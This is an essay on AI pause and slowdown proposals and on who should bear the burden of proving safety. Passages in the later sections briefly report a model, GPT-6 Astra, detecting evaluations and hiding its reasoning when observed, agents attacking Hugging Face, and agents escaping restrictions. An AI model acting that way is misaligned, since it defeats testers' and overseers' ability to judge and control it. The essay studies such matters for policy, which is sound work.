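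Anthropic therefore delays its next model until it has better assurance, but keeps to its overall course until somebody refutes the case for it. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a six-week delay sacrifices little, while leaving the field would sacrifice a lot and be hard to reverse. But a developer could also slow down for much longer than six weeks without giving up. In September, Amodei himself wrote that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He wants that time only if other companies slow down too.

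## What proposals to slow or pause AI require as evidence

Campaigners, academics and staff at the leading AI companies have proposed slowing all of those companies at once, and since the autumn of 2026 chief executives have too. The proposals differ widely in what would trigger a stop, what would allow work to resume, and who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they had good reason to be confident that the risks were manageable. They didn't claim to have found a danger in any particular model. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable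 doubt". The signatories presumably wanted much more than the 90 per cent certainty that people often read into that phrase, which would permit a system with a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, a risk that even Altman calls unacceptable.

Dario Amodei didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he explained in September 2026 that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. The signatories wanted evidence of safety before development continued, but Amodei wanted to see dangerous abilities before slowing down, so they could have disagreed about the pause even if they agreed about everything GPT-4 could do.

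The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Public support would show consent, which Häggström also asks for, but it isn't evidence of safety, because voters could reject a safe system or welcome a dangerous one.

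A month later Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors would check that chips were doing only permitted work and review the code of permitted training runs for new methods.

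The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, asks for much less. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that someone can sign without believing there is enough evidence to use the tools yet. Fist and Khan take a similar view in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They are unsure how large the risk is, so they recommend preparations that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

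In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing AI development by having factories stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. They assume that the United States and China will both come to want it, provided each can verify the other's compliance. Neither government would need to find that a particular model was dangerous. Holliday thinks that if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure, politicians might quickly change their minds about what is reasonable.

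### The chief executives' proposals

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for a law. Eli Lifland quotes most of them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, accept mandatory outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". It could also block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

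Amodei's remaining principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could make the wait much longer. The agency would need evidence that the model is more capable, but not that it is dangerous.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says these conditions are much easier to satisfy than those in the one federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that this industry draft from October would have let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, whatever its chief executive, Amodei, writes. Amodei says that passing his principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's position on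 the next strong bill will be better evidence than either man's prediction.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. Proving that a system is perfectly aligned would not exempt it from the limits, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

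OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is presumably why OpenAI would also use other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

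| Proposal | What would start the stop | What would end it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No further evidence | At least six months, used to write safety rules | Laboratories and outside experts, with governments stepping in if laboratories refuse |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No further evidence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Scientists and the public |
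| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Agreement between states | Consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work | Member states |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet, since it asks only for the tools | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chips that can't train, October 2026 | The US and China both want a pause and can verify it | About ten years | The two governments |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safety | Adequate safety, or the end of the waiting period | Public authorities |
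| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | A model reaches the next capability threshold | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards | Not specified for each threshold, and society for the final limit |

Both chief executives would let development run until a model reaches a threshold, so their plans work only if somebody notices in time that it has. The 2023 letter, the 2025 statement and the draft treaty avoid that problem because they would stop development first, but they rely on somebody being able to tell when it is safe to restart.

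### How a pause would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke examined major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies an achievement that would end it. Most set out how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. A treaty to pause AI until it is safe would therefore need a clause specifying what would end the pause, and diplomats have little practice in writing such clauses.

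Scientific consensus, the draft treaty's condition for a restart, is close to what people want to know, but it is hard to verify. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after months of argument. If a restart requires nearly all experts to agree, the most pessimistic ones can block it, and the pause may last longer than the danger. Companies that want to restart would also have a reason to influence the experts, as would anyone who wanted the pause to continue for reasons unrelated to the danger.

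Finke considers giving the experts narrower questions, like the list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics that carry prizes. One might be how to build AI with provable guarantees about its behaviour. It is easier to check whether someone has solved such a problem, but solving every problem on the list might still not make superintelligence safe.

A fixed term, like the ten years for the chips, is the easiest condition to verify, but like Gan's deadline, it ends whether or not anyone has made AI safe. If developers are confident that governments won't renew it, they can spend its last years preparing to race.

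Finke recommends pausing for a fixed period and setting up a new organisation at the start, which would then specify the conditions for relaxing the pause. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Postponing the choice of evidence has option value because people will know more later. But governments would have to join without knowing what conditions they would need to meet for the pause to be relaxed, and some would probably refuse.

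A pause may also have to end before the evidence is ready. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), such a deal holds only while each country would have time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time shrinks as computing power grows. Suppose a secret project would need 24 months to gain a decisive lead, its rival needs six months to respond, and growing computing power halves the project's time every year. After two years of the pause, the project would need only six months, leaving the rival no margin even if neither country had cheated. A five-year pause would then also need limits on chips, however close researchers were to a solution.

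### Who has to prove safety

Some opponents of pausing AI put the burden of proof on those who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. This is partly a sensible argument about probability. If one new technology in 1,000 turned out to be catastrophic, someone who knew nothing else about AI should put its chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. If experts were ten times as likely to raise the alarm about a catastrophic technology as about a harmless one, their alarm should raise that estimate to about 1 per cent, which is already the launch threshold when the gain is 10 and the loss is 990. This estimate already includes the good record of past technologies, so anyone who also uses that record to demand stronger proof counts it twice.

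Some opponents defend a broader rule, that nobody should ban a technology because of abstract arguments, since people can invent such arguments against almost anything. Suppose people make abstract arguments against 100 technologies, of which one would cause a disaster and the other 99 would each bring a gain of 10 units. Banning all 100 would give up 990 units, so the rule is a good one only if the disaster would do less than 990 units of harm. Extinction would do far more harm than that, relative to the gains from most technologies. The past record of abstract warnings doesn't help either, because nobody would be left to record a warning of extinction that came true.

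*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes that AI developers bear the burden of proof. A regulator would set limits on particular risks, and a developer would have to produce evidence that its work stays below them. In many other schemes, a model counts as safe if outside testers find no dangers. People who want the burden on developers object to these schemes because they place it on the testers. The suggested evidence includes technical evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as evidence about the company's information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

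Critics reply that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for an advanced model, so requiring one amounts to a ban. They are right if the standard is literally proof, but Wasil and his co-authors ask for less. How many systems their rule would stop depends on how much risk the regulator allows. Suppose the best available evidence can show only that a system's risk is below 3 per cent. A regulator with a limit of 10 per cent would approve it, and one with a limit of 1 per cent would refuse, even if the true risk was 0.5 per cent.

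The stricter regulator has in effect banned such systems until the evidence improves, but that may still be the right decision. If two in every 100 of them were dangerous, refusing all 100 would give up gains of 980. It would prevent losses of 1,980 if each disaster caused a loss of 990, but only 180 if each caused a loss of 90, so the ban would be worthwhile in the first case but not the second. Because the rule works as a ban, its supporters should admit how much they expect it to stop. A national rule would also leave foreign developers free to continue.

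Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have the opposite worry, that case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. They argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model will be. Their colleagues would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which requires no judgement about any single model. Both worries arise from the lack of reliable tests. Without them, requiring companies to show safety would stop nearly everything if the regulator treated inconclusive evidence as a failure, but very little if companies could pressure it into accepting weak evidence.

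The release of GPT-6 Astra shows why it matters whether inconclusive evidence allows a launch or blocks it. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had added safeguards by then, so it had some evidence for releasing the model. But the rule that Wasil and his co-authors propose would have required OpenAI to wait, because the testers couldn't judge whether the model was safe.

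### Splitting the burden

One compromise is to divide the burden of proof. Critics must first describe a credible route to catastrophe, and each developer whose project they identify must then provide evidence that its own system is safe. Take the 100 projects from the inspector's example, 10 of them dangerous. Suppose critics can describe such a route for 20 projects, including 9 of the dangerous ones. The other 80 developers have nothing to prove. If the evidence then clears 10 of the 11 harmless projects in the group and wrongly clears one dangerous one, the rule produces one false alarm and two missed dangers. If no developer can produce good enough evidence, the rule bans all 20 projects, the most it can stop, with 11 false alarms and one missed danger.

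How well this compromise works for AI depends on how specific the critics' arguments have to be. If a general argument about superintelligence is enough, every frontier project falls into the suspect group at once, and the compromise becomes the duty that Wasil and his co-authors want. Some sceptics would ask for more. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, gives little credence to claims that AI may soon act on its own motives, and calls for careful study of the actual pathways to catastrophe. It still treats the conduct of the agents that attacked Hugging Face as cause for concern, so even these sceptics might accept that critics have met the first part of the burden for hacking, though not for human extinction.

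*If-then commitments* divide the burden of proof one capability at a time. In the example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure consumers couldn't easily get that help from it, delaying release or development if necessary. People can agree to this while disagreeing about whether the danger is near. The companies' safety frameworks follow the same pattern, and so does the part of Amodei's plan that ties safety standards to capability.

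A commitment to stop at a set threshold works well when people can describe the danger, test for it, and know which safeguards would be enough. Nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough for superintelligence. A government could still make the commitment, but developers might cross the threshold before anyone had measured it.

### Policy that follows evidence and policy that produces it

Legislators often say they want evidence-based AI policy, but the phrase can mean very different things. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should follow the evidence and help generate it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

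Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors also note that the AI industry influences what researchers study and what the public gets to see. For example, outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. A regulator who must show danger first may need help from the companies it wants to regulate, as the engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing needed help from managers.

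The tobacco and oil cases are persuasive partly because the warnings turned out to be right. Officials who kept the streptococcus vaccine out of trials for decades made the opposite mistake of being too cautious. These cases don't provide a general standard of evidence for AI.

The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper et al. propose 15 goals for regulators, all meant to help people identify and study risks, and Bommasani et al. would support many of the same measures. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and produces evidence, so weak evidence of danger should be enough to justify it. Someone who demands proof of harm before supporting even this duty prolongs the lack of evidence that she gives as her reason for waiting.

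People could still disagree about what to do if the evidence might come too late. Reports of small accidents can show how AI agents escape their restrictions, but not how often superintelligence would cause extinction. Governments will have to choose a standard for that danger that indirect evidence can meet, or accept that their policy is to let development continue.

### Do people want proof first?

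Polls suggest most people would put the burden of proof on developers. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside its 2025 statement. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable and people who would never accept it.

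In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent would outlaw AI smarter than humans. At least 27 per cent therefore supported the requirement but not the ban. The two questions concerned different kinds of AI, but the gap is some evidence that many people don't think requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban.

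In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project. This sponsor had priorities other than AI safety, as Eric Schmidt founded it to strengthen America's position in technology. Asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Late in 2026, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, still put support for safety rules at four in five, and added that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

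The Gallup question is the fairest of these because it mentions what people would give up, but it is about rules in general, not proof. None of the polls asked respondents how much risk could remain in a "proven safe" system. People commonly call an approved medicine safe even though it kills a few patients, so a respondent who wants proof might accept a risk of one in 100,000 or no risk at all. The polls show which side most people think should bear the burden of proof, but not their launch threshold.

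### Pause first, or negotiate first?

The AI Futures Project favors pausing without waiting for further evidence about a particular model. In its reply to Amodei, Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

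Amodei considers a pause both undesirable and infeasible, and the two claims require different evidence. He thinks it undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can make AI safe. He explains his doubt about feasibility in his September essay, which lists forms of international cooperation from banning plainly dangerous uses to a broad pause. He thought a broad pause unlikely soon because countries would struggle to verify it and somebody might cheat, according to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*. Serious talks would be the best test of that belief. Holliday, one of the researchers behind the chip proposal, thinks an American pause might make China more interested in one, though a country that has already stopped has less to offer in exchange.

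They disagree most about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and that America can't slow down for that long on its own. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the United States couldn't take even the year or two that Amodei describes without falling behind, unless China cooperated or the American lead grew. Amodei hopes that chip export controls will help to hold China back.

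Lifland estimates that Amodei's measures would gain much less than a year. His group's model suggests that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These figures are very uncertain, but the measures would have to be several times as effective as Lifland thinks to gain even one year.

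Whether to pause before negotiating depends on the chance of a deal and the damage if talks fail. Suppose, with the usual gain of 10 and loss of 90, that the race carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and a deal would cut it to 5 per cent. The deal is then worth 15. If failed talks reduced America's lead and raised the risk to 22 per cent, the expected loss from failure would be 2. Ignoring the delay itself, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a deal is above about 12 per cent. If failure raised the risk to 30 per cent, the chance of a deal would have to be at least 40 per cent. Pausing for talks can therefore make sense even if they will probably fail.

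The weak point in Lifland's plan is the evidence that would end the pause. A government that is catching up has good reason to prolong the talks, so American officials might never be sure that they had failed. A fixed end date would deal with this. Development would resume after, say, three months unless China had by then accepted inspections, which outsiders can see.
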